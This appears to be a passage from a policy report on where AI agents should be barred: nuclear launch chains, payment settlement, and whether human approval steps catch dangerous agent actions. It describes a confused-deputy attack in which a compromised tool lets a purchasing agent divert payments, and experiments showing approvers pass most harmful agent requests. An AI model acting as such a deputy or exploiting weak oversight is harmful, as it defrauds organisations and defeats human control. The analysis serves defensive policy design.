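The White House then made such limits harder to impose. NSPM-11 requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year. It also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially alter a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval.

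The government has a reasonable argument. If a supplier can turn off a system in the middle of a battle, soldiers may die because of a decision by a company that nobody elected. A hacker who broke into the supplier could also turn it off. Most people would not want private companies to decide which lawful weapons a democracy may have.

But the argument is about who should set the limits, so it gives no reason to go without them. Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's former chief responsible AI officer, thinks Congress should set them. Michael Horowitz, who formerly ran the Pentagon office that dealt with this policy, also wants Congress to take a larger role, and he doubts that people will trust the administration to carry out even the sensible parts of the memorandum. The case for a statute is stronger still for nuclear weapons, because the alternative is to depend on the terms each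 supplier can negotiate.

### What other governments have promised

Britain said in 2022 that it would maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, whatever use it made of AI in its strategic systems. That summer, at a review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Britain, France and the United States jointly committed to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. The wording is close to that of the American posture review and, at least on paper, covers the actions that inform and carry out a decision as well as the decision itself.

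The understanding between the United States and China is narrower. On 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries had said this together. The statement is not legally binding, and it covers only that decision, not the use of AI in warning systems. Russia took no part in either commitment.

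The nuclear powers have shown little interest at the United Nations in going further. In November 2025, the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, for a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it. Three of those four had already promised human control in writing, so they can't have objected to that principle.

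Opponents of UN action on military AI have mostly objected to the choice of forum or to international control itself. Russia voted against resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, arguing that the subject belongs with the expert group that meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. India gave much the same reason in 2023. The Geneva group works by consensus, so any member can block a result, and governments there still disagree about what an autonomous weapon is, according to Just Security. The American objection has become broader, and in September 2025 White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

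None of these promises comes with inspections, so a government that secretly gave an agent a larger role would face little risk of getting caught. The promises still have some value, because officials who wanted to automate a launch decision would have to break a public commitment by their own head of government.

### Locks and keys

Long before AI agents existed, American officials worried that an American or allied officer might use a nuclear weapon without permission. Around 1960, members of Congress who visited NATO bases in Europe found American bombs loaded on allied aircraft, sometimes with a single American guard. In 1962, President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe.

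A permissive action link is a lock inside the weapon that keeps it from arming until somebody enters the right code. The crew that looks after the weapon doesn't have the code, which arrives with the order to use it. Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong guesses. The lock is an enforcement point in the sense relevant to AI agents because it is separate from the person or software giving the command, every command has to pass through it, and it can block them.

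A separate rule, the two-person rule, forbids anyone from being alone with a nuclear weapon or carrying out a critical step alone. In an American missile launch centre, two officers have to turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Normally the crew of a second launch centre has to do the same before any missile launches.

These measures suggest that a ban is much stronger when the forbidden party lacks the means to act. An agent with no code, key or connection to the launch equipment can't fire a missile, even if it reasons badly or an attacker persuades it to try. A statute that bars AI from the launch decision would be much more effective if it also barred agents from holding or transmitting launch codes.

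But commanders resisted the locks because they feared that a missing code would stop a legitimate launch. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, reported that the Air Force kept the launch codes for its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros until 1977, which the Air Force has denied. American missile submarines got a comparable lock only in the late 1990s. British submarines have never had one and rely on the discipline of their crews. Even for nuclear weapons, then, technical barriers took decades to add, and some were never added. A lock on an AI agent would face the same pressure from people who care more about the system working when they need it than about preventing unauthorized actions.

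Neither measure protects against a bad order from someone authorized to give it. The two officers are responsible for confirming that an order is genuine, not for checking whether the attack it responds to is real. The two-person rule doesn't apply to the president. It also works only if the two people are independent, and two agents running the same model would be more like one officer than two.

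### Does a ban on the decision leave the warning untouched?

Critics object that a narrow ban, which covers only the launch decision, protects the wrong step. A president with eight minutes to decide depends completely on the warning system. If an AI model in that system falsely detects 200 incoming missiles, requiring a human decision may not prevent a mistaken launch.

AI could make mistaken nuclear launches more common even if it worked well, as some invented figures show. Suppose a false alarm convincing enough to reach the president occurs once every 10 years, and presidents are so sceptical that they would launch in response to only 1 in 100. That makes one mistaken launch every 1,000 years. Now suppose an AI system cuts false alarms to one every 100 years, and its good record leads presidents to trust it enough to launch in response to 1 in 5. Mistaken launches would then happen once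 every 500 years, twice as often as before.

The new trust would also be unjustified. If real attacks come once in 1,000 years and neither system misses one, the old system produces 100 false alarms for each real one and the new system produces 10, so ten out of eleven alarms from the new system are still false.

AI could also remove the independence between sensors. Satellites and radars use different physics, so they are unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose the satellites give a convincing false alarm once a year and the radars wrongly confirm 1 in 1,000 of these. The combined system then fails once in 1,000 years. If a single model interprets both sets of data and carries 1 in 10 of its satellite mistakes over to the radar data, the combined system fails once in 10 years. The same problem arises when an agent has write access to both the control system and the shutdown system of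 a pressure vessel.

The objection is therefore correct, and it supports adding rules about warning, but a ban on AI making the launch decision still serves a purpose. A person who makes the decision can doubt the alarm, as a Soviet officer did in 1983. If an agent had authority to launch, no person would have that chance. A hurried president might not use it, and the early evidence from AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 war in Iran is not encouraging.

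Banning AI from warning systems altogether would go too far. These systems have always used software, and a model that recognised a rocket carrying a satellite, or sunlight reflecting off clouds, could prevent a false alarm from reaching anyone. The Gillibrand bill seems to allow such uses, since its ban covers targeting and launch but not warning. A better rule would keep at least one complete warning channel, from sensor to officer, free of machine learning, and would require officers to tell the president which parts of an assessment came from AI. Neither the Senate committee's nuclear ban nor Gillibrand's includes such a rule.

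Governments could also reduce the danger of false alarms by refusing to launch on warning alone. If a president waited for evidence of explosions, most mistakes by sensors or models would not lead to a launch. The United States has never promised to wait, partly because an attack might destroy its land-based missiles before it could launch them.

### Which steps belong in the exclusion zone?

The decision to launch nuclear weapons fails every test for leaving a matter to case-by-case approval. It is irreversible, the worst outcome is close to the worst that people can cause, there is no time to correct a mistake, and retaliation would spread the damage. If several countries used similar models, those models might make the same mistake in the same crisis. No leader has ever had to decide whether to answer a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons, so there is no record to learn from. By the rule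 of three, it would take 3,000 such crises without a wrong decision to show that an agent would decide wrongly less than once in 1,000.

The best argument for automating nuclear launch decisions is speed. In 2019 two American defence scholars, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles were shrinking the time to respond so much that the United States might need an automated response. Without one, an enemy might hope to destroy the American leadership before anyone could give an order. The danger is real, but an AI agent is a poor solution because submarines at sea would survive a surprise attack and could retaliate hours or days later. Waiting too long would lose some of the land-based missiles, but that is less harmful than starting a war by mistake.

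In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter. By most accounts, if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to a few officers in a bunker. Perimeter used fixed logic, and a launch still required the officers to act.

Perimeter also shows a flaw in bans that mention only AI. Fixed logic is a good replacement for an agent controlling a petrol tank or a power line, but it would be nearly as bad as an agent for a nuclear launch, because an engineer can't write down in advance when to start a nuclear war. A statute that prohibits "AI" from making the decision might still allow a simple program to make it. The 2025 act's phrase "positive human actions" avoids this problem by stating who must act. A nuclear ban should also state what may not act.

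The other steps need different rules:

| Step | Could anyone correct an AI mistake in time? | Sensible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Often, if an independent sensor disagrees | Allow narrow models beside a channel without them |
| Assessment | Sometimes, within a few minutes | AI may advise; an officer makes the judgement |
| Options and targeting | Yes in peacetime planning, hardly in a crisis | AI may check and draft in peacetime; people choose the targets |
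| Decision | No | People only, with no exceptions |
| Authentication | Hardly | Fixed cryptographic checks and people; no agents |
| Transmission | Hardly | Fixed logic; no agent may hold or send a launch code |
| Launch | No | A human action at every launch; no agents |

Targeting is the hardest of these. Planners have months to review a peacetime plan, and an AI model might find a hospital they had overlooked near a target. But a president in a crisis can choose only from the options already prepared, and an agent that had drafted them all could shape the outcome considerably without issuing any command. Gillibrand's ban on selecting targets would deal with most of this risk, but would still seem to let a model check the targets that people had chosen.

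Banning agents from authentication, transmission and launch sacrifices very little, because the messages are short, the rules are fixed, and the existing equipment has worked for decades without an agent's discretion. A launch crew needs the same answer from the system every time, and an agent is the wrong tool for that.

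## Should AI agents be able to settle payments?

A central bank's settlement system, like the equipment that checks a launch code, has to apply the same rules every time, but it does so all day. Fedwire, the main American system, handles around 800,000 payments worth more than $4 trillion on an average working day. An AI agent could take part in a payment long before the payment reaches such a system, and the harm the agent can do depends mostly on the stage at which it gets involved.

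### One payment from start to finish

Suppose a company buys a factory for $200 million. The company banks with Bank A and the seller with Bank B.

1. Someone in the company's finance department enters the payment, and a colleague approves it.
2. Bank A checks that these people have the authority to pay, that the company has the money and that the seller is not under sanctions.
3. Bank A's cash manager decides when to send the payment, which waits in a queue until then.
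4. The central bank, where both banks hold accounts, checks that Bank A has enough in its account, subtracts $200 million and adds it to Bank B's.
5. Bank B credits the seller.

Most central banks settle large payments this way, one at a time and in full, through a real-time gross settlement system. At step 4, the payment reaches settlement finality, the legal point after which it cannot be reversed. If the company typed the wrong account number, Bank A can't take the $200 million back. It has to ask the recipient for the money, and sue if the recipient refuses. In August 2020, Citibank meant to pay about $8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon but sent them nearly $900 million. Some lenders kept about $500 million in total, and it took Citibank two years and an appeal to win the right to recover it.

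Finality protects the rest of the payment system when a bank fails. Bank B can pass on money from Bank A within seconds, knowing that nobody will reclaim it even if Bank A fails an hour later. Without that certainty, one bank's failure could undo a whole day of payments between banks that had done nothing wrong.

Step 3 is harder than it looks because liquidity, the money a bank has available for settlement, is expensive. A bank can borrow more from the central bank during the day, but it has to pledge assets it could have used elsewhere, so it would rather pay with money other banks have just sent. Suppose A owes B $100 million, B owes C the same, and C owes A the same. If A pays first, B and C can pass the money on, so all three payments settle and A gets its $100 million back. If each bank waits for another to pay first, nothing settles, which bankers call gridlock.

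### Why the core is different

If a shopping agent buys the wrong fridge for $900, the shop can refund the money or the buyer can dispute the card charge. Either way, the original payment stays settled and the shop's bank sends a second payment back, under rules the shop accepted when it agreed to take cards.

Suppose the settlement system itself credits Bank B with $10 billion that nobody sent. Bank B releases its queued payments, and within minutes the money has gone to dozens of other banks, which pay it on. Each of those payments is final. The central bank can ask Bank B to return the $10 billion, but Bank B no longer has it, and cancelling the later payments would take money from banks that were entitled to receive it.

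A settlement system does much less harm by stopping than by making wrong entries. On 20 October 2014, the Bank of England's settlement system was down for about nine hours, which held up house purchases across Britain. The Bank kept it open into the evening, and the payments went through. So a settlement system, unlike a power grid, has something close to a safe state, at least for a few hours.

### Four places for an agent

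| Place | What the agent decides | What usually happens to a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Buying for a consumer | What to buy, and how to pay | A refund or a card dispute |
| Approving a company's payments | Which invoices to pay, and to whom | The company asks for the money back, and may not get it |
| Managing a bank's liquidity | How much to borrow, and which payments go first | Payments arrive late, or the bank borrows too much |
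| Operating the settlement system | Which entries appear in the central bank's ledger | It spreads to other banks as final payments |

*How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, an International Monetary Fund note by Davidovic and Tourpe (2026), divides the payment process into three layers. In the first, agents work out what the user wants. In the second, fixed rules decide whether to authorise the payment, and the third settles it. Agents typically don't operate in the settlement layer. Davidovic and Tourpe accept that agents could do limited jobs there, such as reconciling records, but prefer to keep them out for the sake of legal certainty.

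The scheme also puts liquidity management in the settlement layer. It would be a mistake for a ban on AI agents settling payments to include liquidity management, because a cash manager chooses when to submit a payment but does not decide whether the central bank's system accepts it.

Stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value, make the boundary harder to draw. A consumer's agent that holds the key to a stablecoin wallet can write to the ledger without going through a bank. Some wallets enforce spending limits and lists of permitted recipients in code, and these may be the only checks on the agent's payments before they settle.

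### How a company's agent can pay a thief

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a hypothetical organisation that lets an agent handle purchasing. To avoid delays, the organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. Other agents gradually come to rely on the agent's output. An attacker then breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits its privileges, changes contracts and approves payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

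Security engineers call this a "confused deputy" attack, in which someone without authority gets an authorized program to act for them. In the factory example, the attacker would only need to replace the seller's account number before the agent approved the payment. Bank A would receive a valid instruction from a genuine customer with enough money, so every check after step 1 would work as designed and the central bank would settle the payment.

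A signed mandate, which several payment companies are developing, would not necessarily help. It proves cryptographically that the customer allowed the agent to make payments of a certain kind, but this agent did have permission. Davidovic and Tourpe also point out that under most payment law, each order is expected to be traceable to an instruction from the account holder, whereas an agent may make thousands of payments under one general instruction. If one of those payments goes to a thief, it is unclear who bears the loss.

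Criminals already trick staff into changing account numbers. An AI agent makes this worse mainly because the organisation has given it jobs that several people used to do. One person agreed the contract, another entered the supplier's bank details and a third approved the invoice, so a thief had to fool more than one of them. An agent that can approve payments should likewise be unable to change who receives them. Checking its permissions at each action would also help.

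### The cash-management experiment

The best direct evidence on agents in interbank payments comes from a working paper of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. In *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, Aldasoro and Desai (2025) asked OpenAI's o3 model to act as a bank's cash manager. The model had no special training and no access to a real system. It read a few sentences about the situation and answered a question.

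| Situation | Choice | Same answer in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| $10 available; two $1 payments waiting; an urgent $10 payment may come next | Hold both | 10 |
| $10 available; payments of $1 and $2 waiting; 90% chance of receiving $2; 50% chance of an urgent $10 payment next | Send $1, hold $2 | 9 |
| Liquidity costs 1.5%; $5 to pay now; 90% chance of an urgent $10 payment next; 99% chance of receiving $5 in each period | Start with $5 | 8 |

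The agent was very cautious in the first scenario. It still held both small payments in all ten runs when the chance of an urgent payment was 1%, and in seven of ten when it was 0.1%. Changing the amounts to billions of dollars made no difference. Aldasoro and Desai see this as prudent. The prompt didn't mention any cost of delay, so the agent had little reason to take a risk. But a bank that held payments because of a 1 in 1,000 chance of an urgent one would annoy its customers.

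They describe the second choice as not fully optimal. Sending the $1 payment leaves $11 if the expected $2 arrives and $9 if it doesn't. Sending the $2 payment instead would leave $10 or $8. Whichever payment the agent sends, the bank can cover the urgent payment only if the expected money arrives, so the agent delayed the larger payment for almost no benefit.

The third scenario is the most revealing. According to the summary of its reasoning, the agent considered the case where both incoming payments fail and put the chance of having to borrow at 0.00045. But with only $5 to start with, the bank is short if either of them fails. The chance of that, when the urgent payment also comes, is

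0.9 × (1 − 0.99²) = 0.018

or 1.8%, about 40 times higher. Starting with $5 was still the right decision, because another $5 would have cost 7.5 cents to avoid an expected loss of less than a cent. A supervisor who looked only at the agent's decisions would not have noticed the error.

Aldasoro and Desai also had a ChatGPT agent fill in an online form about similar situations. When a question described suspicious instructions, such as several $50 million transfers from a client who usually sent $1 million to $5 million, the agent tended to ask for human help. This is encouraging, but the form included a cue to be suspicious that a real payment queue lacks, because it listed the options to process, defer, verify or flag the instructions.

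The paper concludes that general-purpose models could automate routine cash management, with people kept in the loop for high-stakes decisions. The experiment only weakly supports this. Ten identical answers can't rule out that the model would answer differently a quarter of the time, and the scenarios are far simpler than a real day at a bank. Today's models are much stronger than o3 and would probably get the sum right.

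The experiment also had only one agent and fixed odds, a limitation that a better model wouldn't fix. In reality, a bank's incoming payments are other banks' outgoing ones. If all the banks used the same cautious model, each would be waiting for money that the others were holding back. Suppose this cut the chance of each incoming payment in the third scenario from 99% to 80%, and the agent still started with $5. The chance of a shortfall would rise from 1.8% to 32%. Aldasoro and Desai list synchronised behaviour among the risks and suggest simulating many agents together, which seems the right next experiment.

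### Limits that the trader can't change

Financial regulators have dealt with fast, fallible software before. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, for brokers that trade on an exchange or let customers trade through their connection. Under the rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011), a broker's controls must reject an order before it reaches the exchange if it would exceed a pre-set credit or capital limit, has an unreasonable price or size, or looks like a duplicate. The broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year.

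The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control". It may hand certain regulatory checks to a customer that is a registered broker, but it may not hand over the financial limits. The SEC's reason, given in the adopting release, is that brokers are gatekeepers to the markets.

The rule is a good model for payment agents because it doesn't depend on who or what sends the order, so nobody has to decide whether a program counts as an AI agent. But a broker could put its own agent in charge of the limits and argue that the broker still controlled them. A version for payments should say that no agent may change a limit.

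Knight Capital, a broker responsible for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, shows what happens without such limits. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the firm installed new order software in July 2012, but a technician missed one of eight servers. That server still had a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the part that counted completed trades, so the old function would no longer stop once an order was filled.

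On 1 August, 212 small customer orders reached this server. Over 45 minutes, the server made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it hadn't meant to sell. It lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. While the server was sending erroneous orders, engineers removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which made those send erroneous orders too. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit. At that morning's average pace, the account would have passed its limit in about a second, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop an order.

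No AI was involved, so a ban on agents would not have helped. The market access rule was already in force. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied it, without considering what would happen if the order software failed. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the rule. Requiring firms to have limits does little unless someone outside the firm checks that the limits block orders.

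Under Article 12 of the European rules on *Resilience of Trading Systems*, an investment firm must also be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, and to identify which algorithm and which trader or client was behind each one. ESMA (2017), the EU's markets regulator, explained that the cancel function need not be a single button for everything. In February, ESMA (2026) issued a briefing for national supervisors on controls over algorithmic trading, which also touches on AI because trading firms now use more of it.

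A kill function cancels only unexecuted orders, so it would have stopped Knight's losses from growing but not undone any trades. A payment version could cancel the payments in a bank's queue but not recall those already settled. It would therefore protect a bank far better if its agent lets payments wait than if it sends them at once.

### What central banks and regulators have said

Officials mostly expect agents to spread and want to manage them. In August 2025, Christopher Waller, the Federal Reserve governor who oversees its payment operations, said agentic AI appeared to be the next wave of progress in AI. In September 2026, he said AI could make payments more efficient and secure but also create new risks, according to *Fed's Waller sees transformative potential in AI payments* (Campbell, 2026). *Fed's Waller Eyes Agentic AI Commerce* (Daly, 2026) reports that he also set out the steps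 still needed before agents can shop and pay.

Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, expects agents to be useful in payments between banks as well, for planning, bundling and submitting payments and for managing liquidity (*Agentic Payments*, 2026). It warns of manipulation, unclear liability and herding among similar agents, though agents still have only a small share of the market.

The Bank of England has spoken most about containment. Its Financial Policy Committee asked for further work on agents in payments and markets (Bank of England, *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026). In June, deputy governor Sarah Breeden raised the possibility of kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. In *Agents of change* (2026), she also doubted that keeping a human in the loop for every agent action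 would be realistic. By September, the governor, Andrew Bailey, was calling for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, 2026).

Davidovic and Tourpe warn that a badly designed kill switch for payments could become a single point of failure or let an attacker shut down payments. They prefer several switches with graduated responses. They come closer than the others to proposing an exclusion zone, since they would keep agents from directly executing irreversible transactions without structural safeguards. But they wrote the note to frame the discussion, not to prescribe policy.

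### Which payments belong in an exclusion zone?

Consumer purchases give little cause for a flat ban under the six tests. The sums are small, refunds are common, and agents will soon have a long record of making such purchases. A popular shopping agent could make the same mistake for a million people at once, but at $100 each the total would be $100 million, which a large company could repay.

An AI agent that settles a company's payments should have a limit, because the limit determines how reliable the agent has to be. Suppose an agent saves $5 per invoice. If it can reach an account with $50 million in it, its break-even rate is one loss of the full balance in 10 million invoices, and demonstrating that reliability takes 30 million invoices without such a loss. If the bank caps the agent at $50,000 in total until a person has reviewed its payments, the break-even rate is one loss of that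 amount in 10,000 invoices, and demonstrating it takes 30,000. A large company could process that many in a year. The bank should control the cap, as under the market access rule, because an attacker who controls the company's agent may also control the company's own settings.

A ban could sensibly cover part of the job of managing a bank's liquidity. An agent that can only reorder payments customers have already authorised can make them late or waste liquidity, but it can't send money to a thief. It should not be able to create a payment, change one or raise its own borrowing limit. Some payments also have strict deadlines, and a bank that misses the deadline for paying a clearing house may be treated as in default, so fixed rules should override the agent where necessary to send those payments on time. Supervisors would still have to watch how many banks use the same model, since no single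 bank can see that risk.

Agents should be barred from operating the settlement system because they would have nothing useful to decide. The system checks whether the balance is large enough, then subtracts from one account and adds to another. An agent can't do that any better than the existing program, so even a tiny extra risk of a false entry would outweigh the benefit. This is true even though an agent could gain experience quickly. At 800,000 payments a day, it could complete the 6 million clean decisions from the earlier example in eight working days. Fixed logic can also catch some errors. A payment between two banks never changes the total of their balances, so a simple check would expose the $10 billion that came from nowhere.

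A few decisions about the core do require judgement, such as whether to restart after a fault, restore an old copy of the ledger or suspend a failing bank. These decisions come up too rarely for an agent to build a track record, so people should make them.

The ban also has to cover the core's software, since Knight's disaster began with an installation. This would slow patching at a time when AI is finding security flaws quickly and Breeden wants the financial sector to patch them quickly. An agent could find the flaw, write the patch and test it on a copy of the system, but people should install it and check that it reached every server.

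## Does a human approval step make the decision safer?

Most of the limits proposed so far either replace the agent with a person or put a person between the agent and the actuator. For example, an operator issues the switching order, a launch crew turns the keys, and bank staff install the patch. Involving a person usually makes the decision safer, but often by much less than people expect, and some approval steps hardly help.

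### People make poor monitors

Operators of automated plants had this problem long before AI agents existed. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest. The operator then has to monitor the automatic system and take over when it stops working.

Even a highly motivated person can't effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because they can copy down numbers without taking them in.

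Taking over is also hard because skills fade without practice. An experienced operator who has spent years watching may overcorrect and make the process swing back and forth past its target. Operators who controlled a plant by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone responding to an alarm has no time for that, and an emergency requires more skill than normal operation.

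Bainbridge's third point, which applies most directly to agents, is that a company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator does, then asks the operator to check those decisions. The operator can judge only whether the decisions look acceptable. If an agent weighs a thousand readings before proposing a change, an approver who looks at three of them hasn't repeated its analysis.

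Some recent evidence of skill loss comes from four Polish clinics where doctors began using AI to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. HMP Global Learning Network reports that in examinations done without AI, the doctors found adenomas 28.4% of the time before they began using it and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study was retrospective and observational (Zhou, 2025), so something else may have caused part of the fall.

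### Experiments on people checking AI

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent that asked permission before running commands. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

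An automated checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six of the commands it let through, so together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%.

Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was announcing that its agent would stop asking most users for approval by default. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk, and an engineer at a refinery would presumably be more careful. But Anthropic's real users also approve 97% of permission prompts, although most of those are probably harmless. They reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, perhaps because people think harder about a few large decisions than about many small ones, or because a whole plan contains more to disagree with. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

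The safety of an approval step also depends on what the approver can see. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to decide on 12 requests each, half of them harmful. In one scenario, the user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. That request looks fine unless the approver knows what happened earlier.

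| What the approver saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

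Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Each group had only 20 people, so the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best display, almost a quarter of the harmful requests got through.

People also often don't know when they have missed something. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people worked with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal. The participants resolved 28 of the 71 defects. In 79% of the failures, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking an approver "Are you sure?" would achieve little.

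A visible failure made the participants more alert, but only briefly. They caught half of the hidden defects in the task straight after a visible failure, but only 1 in 11 when a correctly completed task came in between. The sample is small, but the pattern is worrying for a control room where the agent might be right for months.

Experts can also be misled by wrong AI suggestions, though experience may help. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

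Training doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Those who received deliberately wrong advice in three of six cases scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the course helped.

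Other results are more encouraging. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that West Point cadets switched to wrong AI advice at a rate of 3.9%, compared with 9.0% for the general public. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts did something close to their real work. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists spotted most of the model's hallucinations, and cardiologists and the model together made fewer errors overall.

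A certified grid operator would probably catch far more than 13.6% of dangerous commands. But none of these experiments took place in a control room. Nobody has measured how many such an operator would catch, so a regulator shouldn't assume a figure.

### Sixty requests an hour

Even a good approver needs time to review each request. If a control room's agents send 60 requests an hour and each needs three minutes of proper review, that is 180 minutes of work every hour, but two approvers can supply only 120.

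Suppose two approvers receive 60 requests an hour and spend three minutes on each. They clear 40 an hour, so the queue grows by 20. After an eight-hour shift, 160 requests are waiting, and a new one takes four hours to reach the front. To keep up, the approvers could spend only two minutes on each request, so the workload can reduce scrutiny even if no manager orders it.

It's hard to say how much the lost minute matters. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes earlier evidence as mixed on whether time pressure increases automation bias. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but they may have spent some of the extra time fixing the defect.

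A third approver would bring the available review time to exactly the 180 minutes needed each hour, leaving no time for breaks or for requests that arrive in bunches. Four approvers would be busy three quarters of the time. If the agents doubled their output, the control room would need eight to keep the same slack. It would do better to have fixed logic reject or allow the simple cases and send people only the few that need judgement. If those came to ten an hour, one approver would be busy half the time.

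### How many bad requests get through?

Suppose the agents make N requests, a share b of them is dangerous, and the approver catches a share c of the dangerous ones. The number of dangerous actions that go ahead is

N × b × (1 − c)

At 60 an hour, the agents make 525,600 requests a year. If 1 in 1,000 is dangerous, that is about 526 dangerous requests.

| Share the approver catches | Dangerous actions a year | Reduction |
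|---|---|---|
| None | 526 | None |
| 5% (Anthropic's testers after 50 prompts) | 499 | 1.05 times |
| 13.6% (all of Anthropic's testers) | 454 | 1.2 times |
| 75.8% (Hossain and colleagues' best display) | 127 | 4 times |
| 90% | 53 | 10 times |
| 99% | 5 | 100 times |

SIL 1, the lowest grade for a safety function, requires at least a tenfold reduction in risk. The approvers in both experiments would fall short of that. The comparison is rough because a SIL also depends on how engineers design and maintain the system, but it suggests that a plant shouldn't count an approval step as a layer of protection without testing it.

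Approvers also refuse harmless requests. The best group in Hossain and colleagues' experiment refused 14.2% of them. At that rate, if 1 request in 1,000 were dangerous, approvers would refuse about 142 harmless requests for every dangerous one they received, and managers would soon tell them to refuse less often. Half the requests in that experiment were harmful, so the volunteers had good reason to be suspicious. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a long run of ordinary ones, which is closer to real work.

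An approval step can also make the agent's requests worse, because developers who expect the approver to catch mistakes may test the agent less. If the number of dangerous requests doubles and the approver catches half of them, as many get through as would have with no approver.

### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

The best-known argument for keeping a person in the decision comes from an incident near Moscow on 26 September 1983. Shortly after midnight, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was genuine. He correctly reported a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as the heat of rocket engines.

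Petrov reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also didn't fully trust the system, which was new, and the ground radars showed nothing. Even so, he later said he had thought there was about a 50% chance that the attack was real.

Petrov's case is good evidence that human judgement can add something. He used knowledge the system didn't have, about what an American attack would look like, and he doubted the system as a whole instead of just checking its latest reading. He was an engineer who knew its weaknesses, unlike Bainbridge's operator, who has forgotten how the plant works.

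But Petrov's decision is only one case, and by the calculation behind the rule of three, a single correct decision rules out only failure rates above 95%. Nobody knows what another officer would have reported that night, or whether Soviet leaders would have launched if Petrov had confirmed the warning. No real attack has come, so an officer who dismissed every alarm without looking at it would also have a perfect record. Engineers could also have written part of Petrov's reasoning into fixed logic, for example by requiring radar confirmation of any small attack.

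### AI-assisted strikes on Iran in 2026

Petrov had a few minutes to judge one alarm. In the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of Maven, a targeting system built by Palantir. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the total reached 13,000 within a month. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI-supported systems had largely worked as programmed, but that the people behind them may be unable to keep up.

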